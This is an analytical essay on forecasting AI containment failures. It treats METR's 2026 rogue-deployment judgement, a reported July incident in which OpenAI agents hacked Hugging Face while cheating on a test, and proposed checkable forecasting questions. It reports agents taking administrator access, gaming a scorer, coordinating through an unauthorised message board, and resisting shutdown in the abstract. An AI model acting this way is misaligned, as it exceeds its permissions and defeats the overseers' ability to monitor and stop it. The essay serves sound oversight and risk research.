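| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Faster progress in AI generally would raise all four scores, so the four results were closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If they had been independent, their joint probability would have been about 0.2% by the experts' forecasts and about 0.003% by the superforecasters'.

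The experts did better than the superforecasters here, but not necessarily because they understood AI better. Experts may expect a lot from their own field, which makes their forecasts more accurate when the field moves fast. On climate technology, the domain experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters, but their forecasts were less accurate. They expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individual members of both were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

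The Forecasting Research Institute also found no relationship between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so the results as of 2025 give no reason to trust either the people most worried about AI in 2100 or the least worried more than the other group.

This evidence doesn't directly measure confidence in safeguards. But a more capable agent is more likely to get through a boundary, so forecasters who underestimated AI would probably also have overestimated how well a sandbox would contain an agent in 2025, if asked in 2022.

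No one seems to have recorded that judgement about sandboxes in a usable form. James Mickens recalled that some people called escape "a sci-fi eventuality" in 2025, but his recollection fails the rule for admission as evidence of overconfidence. He didn't name the critics, and he was describing objections to his own group's work after events had made those objections look foolish. He told the Harvard Gazette that the critics also said such escapes were not "top of mind" for people who use AI in practice, which is a complaint about priorities that someone could make while believing an escape was quite likely. Reviews of the group's paper from 2025, if anyone kept them, would be much better evidence.

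The opposite claim, that people predicted what happened in July, has similar problems. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's disclosure, argued that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had already led the research group to expect models capable of such an attack. It sensibly treated the model's decision to carry one out, a question of propensity, separately. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, cites exercises in April and June 2025 in which participants responded to an imaginary loss of control at an AI company. According to the institute, these showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind model capabilities. The exercises did take place then, but the title's "knew" is too strong, because the organisers wrote the scenario and so the exercises can't have shown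 how likely it was.

### METR's judgement of May 2026

METR, by contrast, published its judgement on 19 May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored them.

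METR asked whether these agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but lacked the means to make it highly robust, and it expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to "increase substantially in the coming months". METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines a robust deployment as one of significant size that agents could hide from an active company investigation or keep running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR had found that agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at stealth and at anticipating an opponent.

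The events of July gave some support to the claim about small deployments. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to research computers and created accounts there, so they evidently had the means for a rogue deployment. They were trying to cheat on a test, which resembled the behavior METR had described in the spring. METR had found agents routinely deceiving people or overstepping limits to get through hard tasks, but knew of none outside artificial scenarios that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power. Still, nobody has confirmed a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself. METR had also only called a small deployment "plausible", so its claim would have stood even if nothing had happened in July.

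*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) stresses that OpenAI missed several chances to notice the agents' activity, beginning in late May. Going unnoticed for weeks does not make agents robust by METR's definition, which requires them to withstand people who are actively looking for them or trying to stop them. After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement within about a day and shut down most of the workloads within four days. This fits METR's judgement about robustness, but it was an easy test, because the agents had been trying to fool an automatic scorer and there is little sign that they were preparing to survive a shutdown. The detail that fits METR's judgement least well is that OpenAI's deletion of the agents' first message board failed to stop them from building a new one, although the deletion was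 hardly a high-priority effort.

One month can't show whether robustness was rising. METR expected it to rise because capabilities were progressing rapidly, and the best later evidence is about those capabilities. In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reported that progress in abilities relevant to AI research was rapid and becoming harder to measure. But robustness also depends on the defenders, and OpenAI tightened its controls after July, so a deployment could have become easier to find even as agents became far more capable. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Comparing the two would be the most direct test if they use the same definitions.

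METR's judgements about present and future robustness were also hard to contradict as a pair. If agents had resisted shutdown in July, that would have looked like the predicted increase. They didn't, which matches the finding for the spring. METR could have avoided this problem by attaching a number to "substantially" and a date to "the coming months". Even so, it deserves credit for publishing definitions and a predicted direction of change beforehand, which most participants in the dispute had not done.

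### Why remembered failures are a biased sample

Cases selected by outcome can't show whether experts were well calibrated. Suppose experts give each of 1,000 safeguards a 1% chance of failing, and ten fail, exactly as their estimates implied. If a historian writes only about those ten, readers will see ten experts who were 99% sure and wrong, and conclude that experts are overconfident. Similarly, if experts give each of 1,000 disasters a 10% chance and 100 happen, a historian who writes only about the other 900 will make the experts look alarmist.

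Some failures are also missing from the public record. Karger and Schell complained in their 1974 report that managers of penetrated computer systems were very reluctant to release the details. If companies hide most of their failures while journalists make the rest famous, people could come to think failures are either rarer or more common than they are.

To draw a fair sample, researchers would have to choose the judgements before they knew the outcomes. They could take every test environment that a group of AI companies approves in 2027. At the time of approval, a systems engineer, a hardware engineer and a security engineer would each write down the probability that an agent escapes the environment within a year. Outside reviewers would later search all the environments for escapes with equal effort, including those where no alarm went off. The researchers would also have to count environments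 built from the same template as one group.

The reviewers would need far more access than outsiders have had. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data automatically to find out, for example, how often similar incidents occurred in training. Such searches would start to supply the missing denominator.

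Such a count has been made for rockets, though people can still disagree about what it should include. Feynman relied on a range safety officer, Louis Ullian, who had studied all previous flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 of nearly 2,900 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, because the count included early flights that had exposed mistakes in new ones. Anyone making a similar count for sandboxes will have to decide whether to include a company's first attempts.

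A hundred approvals would be enough to catch serious overconfidence. If engineers put the risk at 2% and are right, the chance of six or more failures is less than 2%. If the real risk is 10%, that chance is about 94%. But a hundred approvals are far too few to test a claimed risk of 1 in 100,000. Feynman saw the same problem with NASA's figure and suggested looking for near failures, which should turn up well before a disaster if the risk is much larger than claimed. Reviewers should therefore also record each time an agent gets past one barrier and stops at the next.

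## Which evidence would change whose mind

Recording engineers' estimates before anyone knows the outcomes would help only if the engineers also agree on what each outcome would mean. In the containment dispute they often don't, partly because they disagree about several things at once.

### What the disagreement is made of

Some of the disagreement is about words. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, counted three major incidents in which agents evaded containment. One was AISI's test, though AISI said nothing had escaped. Moody also rejected the word "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism. Three weeks later, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at a US Senate hearing whose title began with "Rogue AI". In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), he wanted policymakers to have reliable information about what people had observed. Observations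 can't settle whether "rogue" or "escape" is the right word, but people can stop arguing about it by naming the event they mean.

Two engineers can find out whether an estimate assumes a sound sandbox by asking each other. How often real sandboxes are sound is a factual question that auditors could answer by checking a few hundred of them.

Engineers who disagree about whether a boundary will hold may also have different models in mind. The one who expects it to hold may be thinking of 2026 agents, and the other of 2029 agents. Evidence can settle this, but most of it will come only as the later models arrive.

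A hypervisor designer might compare sandboxes with cloud servers that strangers safely share, while an investigator might compare them with company networks that intruders get into every week. Suppose the first comparison implies that one sandbox in 1,000 fails each year, and the second implies one in 20. Arguing either expert out of their comparison would be hard, but a year's record of 100 sandboxes would test both. The investigator should expect about five failures and the designer probably none.

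People differ over how much harm is acceptable. Two engineers may both expect a company's tests to cause one serious break-in at a stranger's business every ten years, and still disagree about whether the company should run them. Evidence can show how large the damage would be and who would bear it, but not how much benefit to an AI company would justify harm to someone who never agreed to the risk.

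### How far a finding should move someone

Where the dispute is about facts, the likelihood ratio measures how strongly a finding supports a claim. It is the probability of the finding if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. To use it, people convert their probability to odds (the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false) and multiply:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

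An engineer who is optimistic about containment might put the probability that present models can break a well-built boundary at 20%, while a pessimist puts it at 80%. Both then learn of evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

- The optimist's odds go from 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 to 2.5, which is a probability of about 71%.
- The pessimist's odds go from 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 to 40, which is about 98%.

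The gap between them shrinks from 60 percentage points to about 26, and both now think the claim is probably true. A second, independent finding of the same strength would bring the optimist to 96%. Ten news reports about one break-in would not add up this way, because they are roughly one finding.

An escape through a misconfigured boundary may hardly change either one's mind. If the internet was left open by mistake, an agent could reach it whether or not the agent could have broken through a correctly configured boundary. Suppose the chance of hearing about such an escape in a given year is 30% if the claim is true and 28% if it is false. The ratio is then 1.07, which raises the optimist's estimate to 21% and the pessimist's to 81%. The same escape could be strong evidence for another claim, such as that AI companies often misconfigure their tests.

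Correct predictions are strong evidence for a view only if the rival view made the events unlikely, which people who feel that events have proved them right often overlook. thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, described the investigators' findings about July as "exactly what has been predicted", on several levels. A security engineer who expected break-ins at careless companies would not have been surprised either, so the attack itself does little to show which view is right. But that engineer would probably not have expected hundreds of agents to cooperate through a message board nobody had authorised. Their cooperation is better evidence about how the models behave than about whether a good boundary can hold them.

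### Possible findings and the excuses for them

The table shows the same calculation for the misconfigured boundary and four other findings. All the probabilities are invented and refer to one year. In the public challenge, organisers publish the design of an audited boundary and offer a large prize to anyone whose agent gets out within six months.

| Finding | Chance if present models can break a well-built boundary | Chance if they can't | Likelihood ratio | Optimist moves from 20% to | Pessimist moves from 80% to |
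|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape through a misconfigured boundary | 30% | 28% | 1.07 | 21% | 81% |
| An agent breaks an audited boundary | 30% | 1% | 30 | 88% | 99% |
| An audited boundary survives the public challenge | 30% | 99% | 0.30 | 7% | 55% |
| Model weights turn up running elsewhere, route unknown | 2% | 1.5% | 1.3 | 25% | 84% |
| A rogue deployment lasts for weeks | 3% | 2% | 1.5 | 27% | 86% |

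If an agent broke an audited boundary, the optimist should give up most of their confidence. They could argue that the audit was poor and the boundary wasn't well built, but the strength of that excuse depends on the auditors. The 1% in the table is the chance that the auditors miss a wrong setting and an agent then finds it. If that chance were 5%, the ratio would be only 6, and the optimist would move to 60% instead of 88%. The excuse would be much harder to use if the optimist had approved the auditors and their standard in advance. They could still fairly say that a broken virtual machine is weak evidence about an air-gapped computer.

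A year in which no agent breaks an audited boundary is also evidence. With the table's figures, its likelihood ratio is 70% ÷ 99%, or about 0.7, which would lower the optimist's estimate to 15% and the pessimist's to 74%. A pessimist who would treat a break as strong confirmation is being inconsistent if they ignore a year without one.

The result of the public challenge should trouble the pessimist most. They could reply that the strongest models never took part because AI companies had not released them, or that someone found a flaw and sold it for more than the prize. Both objections are reasonable. If they raise the chance that the boundary survives the challenge from 30% to 80% even when models *can* break it, the pessimist's confidence should fall only to 76%. Organisers could weaken the objections by getting AI companies to enter their unreleased models and by offering a larger prize.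 The pessimist could also reply that next year's models will succeed, which may well be true, but they would then be abandoning their claim about present models.

Finding the model's weights running on a stranger's computers would be alarming, but it would be very weak evidence about the boundary. A human thief or a disgruntled employee could have copied the weights, so either engineer can explain the finding away until someone establishes how they got there. (If the company had published the weights, the finding would need no explanation.) However, it would nearly settle whether the company can still stop the model by switching off its own computers.

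How much a rogue deployment shows depends on whether anyone was looking for it. If it ran for three weeks because nobody checked, the optimist can blame the monitoring. The pessimist can answer that companies often don't check, but that is a claim about organisations rather than boundaries. If a company searched for it and tried to shut it down, and it still ran for three weeks, neither engineer could easily keep believing that operators can always regain control. It might still be weak evidence about sandboxes, because agents inside a company may already have permission to start programs.

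### An organised search for cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of a larger dispute. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an eight-week project to find cruxes about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It brought together 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers and generalists with knowledge of AI. The two groups disagreed about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

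The participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held about 35 moderated one-hour video calls in pairs. They and the researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. Participants estimated how likely each question was to resolve "yes" and how likely a catastrophe would be if it did.

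Rosenberg and colleagues scored the questions in two ways. The value of information is how much a person should expect the answer to change their own belief. If *p* is the person's present probability of catastrophe, *c* the chance they give to a yes, and *y* and *n* their probabilities of catastrophe after a yes and a no, then

value = *c* × *D*(*y*, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × *D*(*n*, *p*)

where *D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) measures how far *q* is from *p*. In the researchers' example, someone puts catastrophe at 20% and a yes at 35%, and would move to 28% after a yes and 15.7% after a no. The score is about 2% of what the person would get from an oracle that simply revealed whether the catastrophe happens. That may sound tiny, but it was typical of the highly ranked cruxes for the concerned group. A dramatic question scores poorly if a yes is very unlikely.

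A question's value of discrimination is how much its answer is expected to narrow the gap between two people. The researchers calculated it for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The best question for 49 of the pairs, counting two versions of it, was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise effective strategies for replicating themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. The question is about copied weights and lasting loss of control, so it concerns what agents could do after a containment boundary has failed.

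Even this crux would reduce the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the middle pair, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael, by only about one point on average. Yael, who was concerned, would go from 22.9% to 30.5% after a yes and to 19.4% after a no, which implies likelihood ratios of about 1.5 and 0.8. Blake, a sceptic, started at 0.2% and would hardly move either way. A yes would therefore widen the gap to about 30 points, even if Blake used Yael's ratio, because that would raise 0.2% to only about 0.3%. The gap narrows on average because both of them thought a no more likely, and a no would make Yael less concerned.

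Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them cited regulation or growing public attention to AI risk rather than the sceptics' arguments. Lack of effort doesn't explain why the groups stayed so far apart, since the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Misunderstanding probably doesn't either, because each group could summarise the other's best arguments well.

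Rosenberg and colleagues found deeper differences in what the groups compared AI with. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group tended to start from the many species that died out after more intelligent ones arrived. The groups were closer on values than their risk estimates suggest, and one sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

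The groups also trusted different people. The concerned group's most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered it said this would not change their views at all, and the question was the one most likely to push the groups further apart. Something similar could easily happen with containment. If a panel of AI safety researchers said a boundary had been broken, many hypervisor designers might want to see the logs before they believed it.

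The study was small, and the researchers chose participants for their disagreement, so it can't show how people with moderate views would have behaved. Participants may also have read the same question differently. If asked to imagine that an AI resists being shut down, a worried person may picture one that defies governments, while a sceptic may picture something that only technically fits the wording. They would then seem to disagree about how to weigh the evidence when they were imagining different events.

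### Where the strongest crux stands

As of late 2026, the three parts of the crux are at different stages. On replication, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that models copied themselves in a test when researchers told them to. UK AISI uses a benchmark called RepliBench to track the skills involved, including obtaining computing power. Its results from the third quarter of 2025 showed several skills improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments.

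UK AISI explains that models that can't do all of RepliBench's component tasks probably can't replicate on their own, but that success on every task wouldn't guarantee that a model could. A sceptic can therefore reasonably remain unconvinced by a high score.

The part about avoiding shutdown has the least support. METR judged in May 2026 that AI companies' internal agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. That falls short of a yes, but it is more than many people would have expected from the sceptics' 1% forecast, and the question still has over four years to run. The concerned group could point to the progress on replication, and the sceptics could answer that surviving a shutdown was always the hard part. The question's wording doesn't settle how to count partial success, and it leaves the evaluator to define "effective".

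The crux also depends on whether people trust the evaluator. METR let companies withdraw from its assessment without public notice, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledged that its work relies on good relationships with the companies. If this makes METR reluctant to report bad news, its alarming verdicts are stronger evidence and its reassuring ones weaker. A sceptic who thinks METR is too quick to see danger would instead give more weight to its reassuring verdicts and less to its alarming ones.

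Another of the 2023 questions asked whether, by 2030, an AI system would be responsible for solving one of a short list of famous mathematical problems. The median sceptic put the probability at 20% and the median concerned participant at 10%. But both groups treated even such an impressive result as weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe. The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe was 0.12% if the answer was yes and 0.10% if it was no, and the concerned group's was slightly lower if the answer was yes.

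### Forecasts that depend on a test result

In August 2025 METR published a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, that applied a similar method to AI research. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, then estimated it again assuming AI had achieved various results in evaluations.

| Assumed result | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
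|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The month-long projects narrowed the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. Neither group would have learned much from a high score on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, since many participants already expected one by 2027. The experts thought faster progress would be more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

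The superforecasters and experts who agreed about speed still disagreed about harm. For each of four extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. METR calls the results only suggestive. The sample was tiny, some answers differed by several orders of magnitude, and participants seem to have interpreted some terms differently. The experts were also atypical of AI researchers because all of them had some experience forecasting AI.

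Researchers could ask systems, hardware and security engineers the same kind of question. Each engineer would estimate the chance that an agent breaks a specified boundary in a given year, then revise that estimate for each of several possible test results. The pilot suggests avoiding results that everyone expects. Claude Mythos Preview has already escaped at least once in every task of the container benchmark, so another model doing the same would change hardly anyone's estimate. A test on a hardened boundary with no planted weakness would probably be more informative, much as the month-long projects were.

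The method can also reveal inconsistent estimates. Suppose an engineer gives a 5% chance that an agent breaks the boundary in 2027, a 50% chance that an agent finds a new flaw in it during a test before then, and a 30% chance of a break in 2027 if an agent does find one. The last two estimates imply at least a 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% chance of a break, which contradicts the first. The engineer would have to change one of the numbers before anyone had run a test.

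### How far discussion moves people

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of an audience at Harvard, taken before and after about an hour of discussion on 11 March 2026. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Both times, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something similarly severe, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded.

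Of the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, 61% chose the same range both times. The average estimate rose by about 6 percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. How much people moved depended on how much they already knew:

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
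| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 512 to 1 for the upward shift among people with a little familiarity. Nine of them moved, all upwards, which would have a 1 in 512 chance of happening if each was equally likely to move either way. This is the largest ratio the result could give, because it uses the hypothesis that fits the data best, chosen after seeing the data. It is evidence that the event changed people's answers, but not that the new answers were more accurate. For the experts, the same calculation gives 4 to 1, because only two people moved.

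The study probably overstates how much discussion changes people's minds in general. The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the researchers, even though the poll was anonymous. There was no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted.

An argument can work like new evidence for someone who has never heard it, but repeating it to an expert should change very little. The 2023 participants hardly converged even after eight weeks. Engineers who have followed the containment dispute since July have probably heard most of the other side's arguments, so another panel discussion is unlikely to change their views much. The result of a public challenge to an audited boundary would be new evidence to all of them.

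## How to turn the disagreement into forecasts that can be checked

A public challenge would be a poor test of the engineers' judgement unless they first wrote down what they expected. People tend to avoid this. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, notes that they will say "AIs can never reason" but not that an AI will never beat a human at Go, because a game of Go could prove them wrong. The claims "no sandbox will hold" and "a proper sandbox would have held" are also hard to prove wrong.

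A precise question can help even before anyone knows the answer. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), a project by the Institute for Security and Technology with the forecasting site Metaculus, says that forecasting "imposes precision requirements", which can expose policymakers' assumptions.

### From "AI can escape" to a question

To turn "AI can escape" into a forecast that can be checked, people have to agree on what counts as an escape, which boundary the AI has to cross, what condition that boundary is in beforehand, how many runs or how long a period the forecast covers, who decides whether an escape happened, and how to score the forecast if nobody discloses anything.

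The earlier question about the hotel was whether its agent would open a forbidden network connection during 2027 from an up-to-date virtual machine with checked network rules. This specifies the event, the boundary, the boundary's condition and the period. But if the owner stops using the agent in February, the answer will almost certainly be no, however weak the sandbox was. The question should therefore be void if the agent does fewer than a minimum number of jobs, say 100.

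It also needs a judge with a stated standard of proof. Manifold's *(AI virus) When will an AI first replicate onto new hardware*, from a site where people bet play money, depends on evidence that is "compelling (to me)", meaning the person who wrote the question. Even if that person is fair, forecasters have to predict a stranger's standard of proof as well as the event. Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?*, which stood at 21% in April 2026, has a clearer standard. It requires each condition to hold by a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning it is more likely true than not. The hotel could adopt that standard and name an auditor to read the network logs.

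Finally, the hotel's owner might keep no logs or refuse to show them. If the question then resolves as "no", the least careful hotels will look the safest. It is better to void the question and publish the reason.

### Questions that forecasters have already answered

Metaculus combines its members' probabilities, while Manifold uses the market price as the probability. Both have hosted questions about AI agents getting into systems they shouldn't.

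Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) had a deadline of 1 January 2025. Its 29 forecasters gave it a 5% chance, and it resolved no. A Manifold question with the same title but a 2033 deadline stood at 88% in April 2025. Quoting only one of these figures could make forecasters look either relaxed or alarmed. The 5% wasn't especially low, because the Metaculus question was open for a single day, 22 days before the deadline. If forecasters were thinking only of those 22 days, the same chance in every 22-day period would add up to about 57% over a year.

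Metaculus instead asked forecasters for a date in *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025). In July 2025 the median answer was July 2028, and the middle half of the probability lay between January 2027 and May 2030. If the attack on Hugging Face counts, it came before that range began. That was a surprise, but even well-calibrated forecasters should see a quarter of events happen before their middle range.

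Two questions about stolen weights have very different forecasts. Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm"* (2026) is about whether OpenAI's agents took any of the company's weights during the July incident, and 14 forecasters gave it 7% in September. Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce*, a question about the theft of model weights before 2027, was at 41% in May. It covers four companies and includes thefts by people, but resolves yes only if a company itself discloses the theft. An automated trader compared the market with its written criteria, estimated 18%, and bet accordingly.

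Forecasters were more confident about replication. In April 2025, Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* gave an 82% chance that an AI system would copy itself onto at least 50 devices before 2030 without continued human control. These forecasts come from small groups, some of them betting play money, so they are more useful as examples of questions than as estimates of risk.

### What a few words can change

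The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released both models.

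The ruling followed the criteria, but it gave no credit to a forecaster who had correctly expected governments to step in soon. Anyone who reads only the headline question will think nothing happened. Manifold's *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model* counts models that are already public as well as unreleased ones. Questions like these should also set a minimum duration. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, the controls kept Fable 5 offline for only 18 days.

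Forecasting questions about containment can also have titles that don't match their resolution criteria. Manifold's *Will a clawdbot have been proven to have exfiltrated*, whose full title also mentions another host, sounds like it is about a bot copying itself to a new computer. Under the criteria, sending out any data without human approval is enough for a yes. The market stood at 67% in February 2026, but some traders may have been betting on the title rather than the criteria.

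Lists of examples make a forecast question clearer, though they can't cover every case. Manifold's *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?* excludes an AI that someone deliberately trains to break out of sandboxes, because the question is about harmful goals that develop spontaneously. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, but nobody had told them to leave it, so a judge could reasonably rule either way.

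LEAP also had trouble with a question about three scenarios for AI progress by 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid. Its report at first stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal pointed out that the panel had instead estimated the percentage of LEAP's own members who would choose "rapid" in 2030. A footnote had described the estimate as a third quantity, the probability that the panel would choose "rapid".

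These quantities can differ a lot. In titotal's example, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert also thinks that the panel would choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress is rapid, and 20% of the time if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 36%

The institute corrected the wording and defended asking about the panel's future verdict, because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count votes. titotal accepted that some questions need to be scoreable, but wanted experts to give their own probability separately. That seems right for containment too. "What share of engineers will say in 2028 that agents can escape?" is easy to score, but someone could answer 60% while believing that agents can't escape.

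Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, raised the problem first. He also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, so respondents who expected less had no way to say so. A LEAP report author replied that respondents could choose the closest match, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

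Bouchard also cited a 2023 survey by the institute on the odds of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X" and were given examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Engineers who estimate small risks of escape should therefore all use the same format, and organisers should test a second format on some of them.

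### Eight proposed questions

The proposed questions below share these rules. The forecast year runs from 1 April 2027 to 31 March 2028, and forecasts close the day before it starts unless otherwise stated. Before then, the organisers name three judges with no financial ties to any AI company. The judges decide by majority on 31 December 2028, using the "more likely than not" standard, and can't rely on anonymous press reports alone. The nine-month wait allows for incidents that are discovered late, such as the one from January 2026 that Anthropic reported in September.

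A participating company has agreed to give independent investigators access to its logs and staff. If it withdraws that access, the judges void its questions and say so publicly.

A registered boundary has written rules about what it forbids. An outside auditor confirms, in the 30 days before the forecast year, that the boundary's settings match the rules and that it has every security fix released more than 14 days earlier. The operator also states how many runs it plans. Questions 1 and 8 are void for any boundary that has fewer than half or more than twice the planned number of runs.

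1. *Will an agent break this registered boundary?* Forecasters answer separately for each of 100 boundaries. The answer is yes if an agent does something across the boundary that the written rules forbid, while the settings still match the rules and no available fix is more than 14 days overdue. Runs in which people planted a weakness or told the agent to get out don't count. If a wrong setting let the agent through, the answer is no.
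2. *Will a surprise check find that at least 6 of the 100 registered boundaries no longer meet the standard?* Auditors visit each boundary once, on a random day that they don't announce. A boundary fails if any setting allows what its rules forbid or if a fix is more than 14 days overdue, whether or not an agent has taken advantage. An operator who refuses the check also fails.
3. *Will an agent copy a participating company's model weights out?* The answer is yes if an agent, without a person's instruction, sends a complete set of unpublished weights to a computer that the company neither owns nor rents. A compressed copy counts if it runs. Part of a set doesn't count, and neither does a test built for the purpose. If weights turn up elsewhere and the judges can't establish how they got there, the question is void.
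4. *Will a rogue deployment at a participating company last more than seven days?* The answer is yes if an agent, acting outside any task that a person gave it, starts another agent that runs on the company's computers for over 168 hours before anyone responsible for those computers learns of it. Knowing that a test is under way isn't enough. Interruptions shorter than 24 hours don't restart the clock. Agents that staff launched don't count, however they behave.
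5. *Will independent investigators attribute more than half of incidents to a misconfigured boundary?* An incident is an unsanctioned action by a participating company's agent against a system that belongs to someone else. Two investigators separately label each one an out-of-scope action, a misconfigured boundary, a broken boundary or undetermined, and a third settles disagreements. Undetermined cases stay in the total. Incidents with the same underlying mistake count once. The question is void if there are fewer than ten incidents.
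6. *Will the median time from first alert to shutdown be under 24 hours?* This covers the incidents in question 5. The clock starts when a monitor or a member of staff first records activity that investigators later link to the incident, even if nobody acts on it. It stops when the operator has shut down every agent involved and none restarts within seven days. An incident without any alert counts as longer than 24 hours.
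7. *Will an outsider discover an incident before the company does?* The answer is yes if an affected organisation announces an intrusion or reports it to the authorities, and the participating company has no earlier dated record linking it to its own agents.
8. *If an agent breaks a boundary's design in a public challenge, will an agent later break a registered boundary of that design?* Forecasters give one probability in case the challenge succeeds and another in case it fails, and they do so before it begins. The challenge must end before the forecast year starts. The judges apply the rules of question 1 and score only the forecast whose condition came true. Both are void if no challenge takes place.

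Without some of these rules, the same 2026 incidents could give opposite answers to a question. For question 5, Anthropic's four incidents, Meta's one, the UK test and the attack on Hugging Face make seven, of which five, or 71%, involved a misconfigured boundary. If a single mistake by the supplier Irregular caused all five and they are counted as one incident, the share falls to one of three, or 33%, and the answer changes from yes to no.

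Counting news items would be worse, because the same event can be counted several times. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents, which publishes AI-generated summaries, lists the July attack at least three times under different dates. The entries are *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), and *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), which adds a second victim.

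Question 6 needs an equally exact definition of when the time from alert to shutdown starts and ends. By the dates in OpenAI's report, the time to shutdown in July was one day if measured from the 19 July alert to the end of the test, but 32 days if measured from the 27 June alert until the company shut down the last version of the main model. Most of the agents attacking Hugging Face had stopped on 12 July, before the later alert, and 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* says nobody knows why. Agents that stop for unknown reasons might start again, so the question measures what the operator did rather than when the agents stopped.

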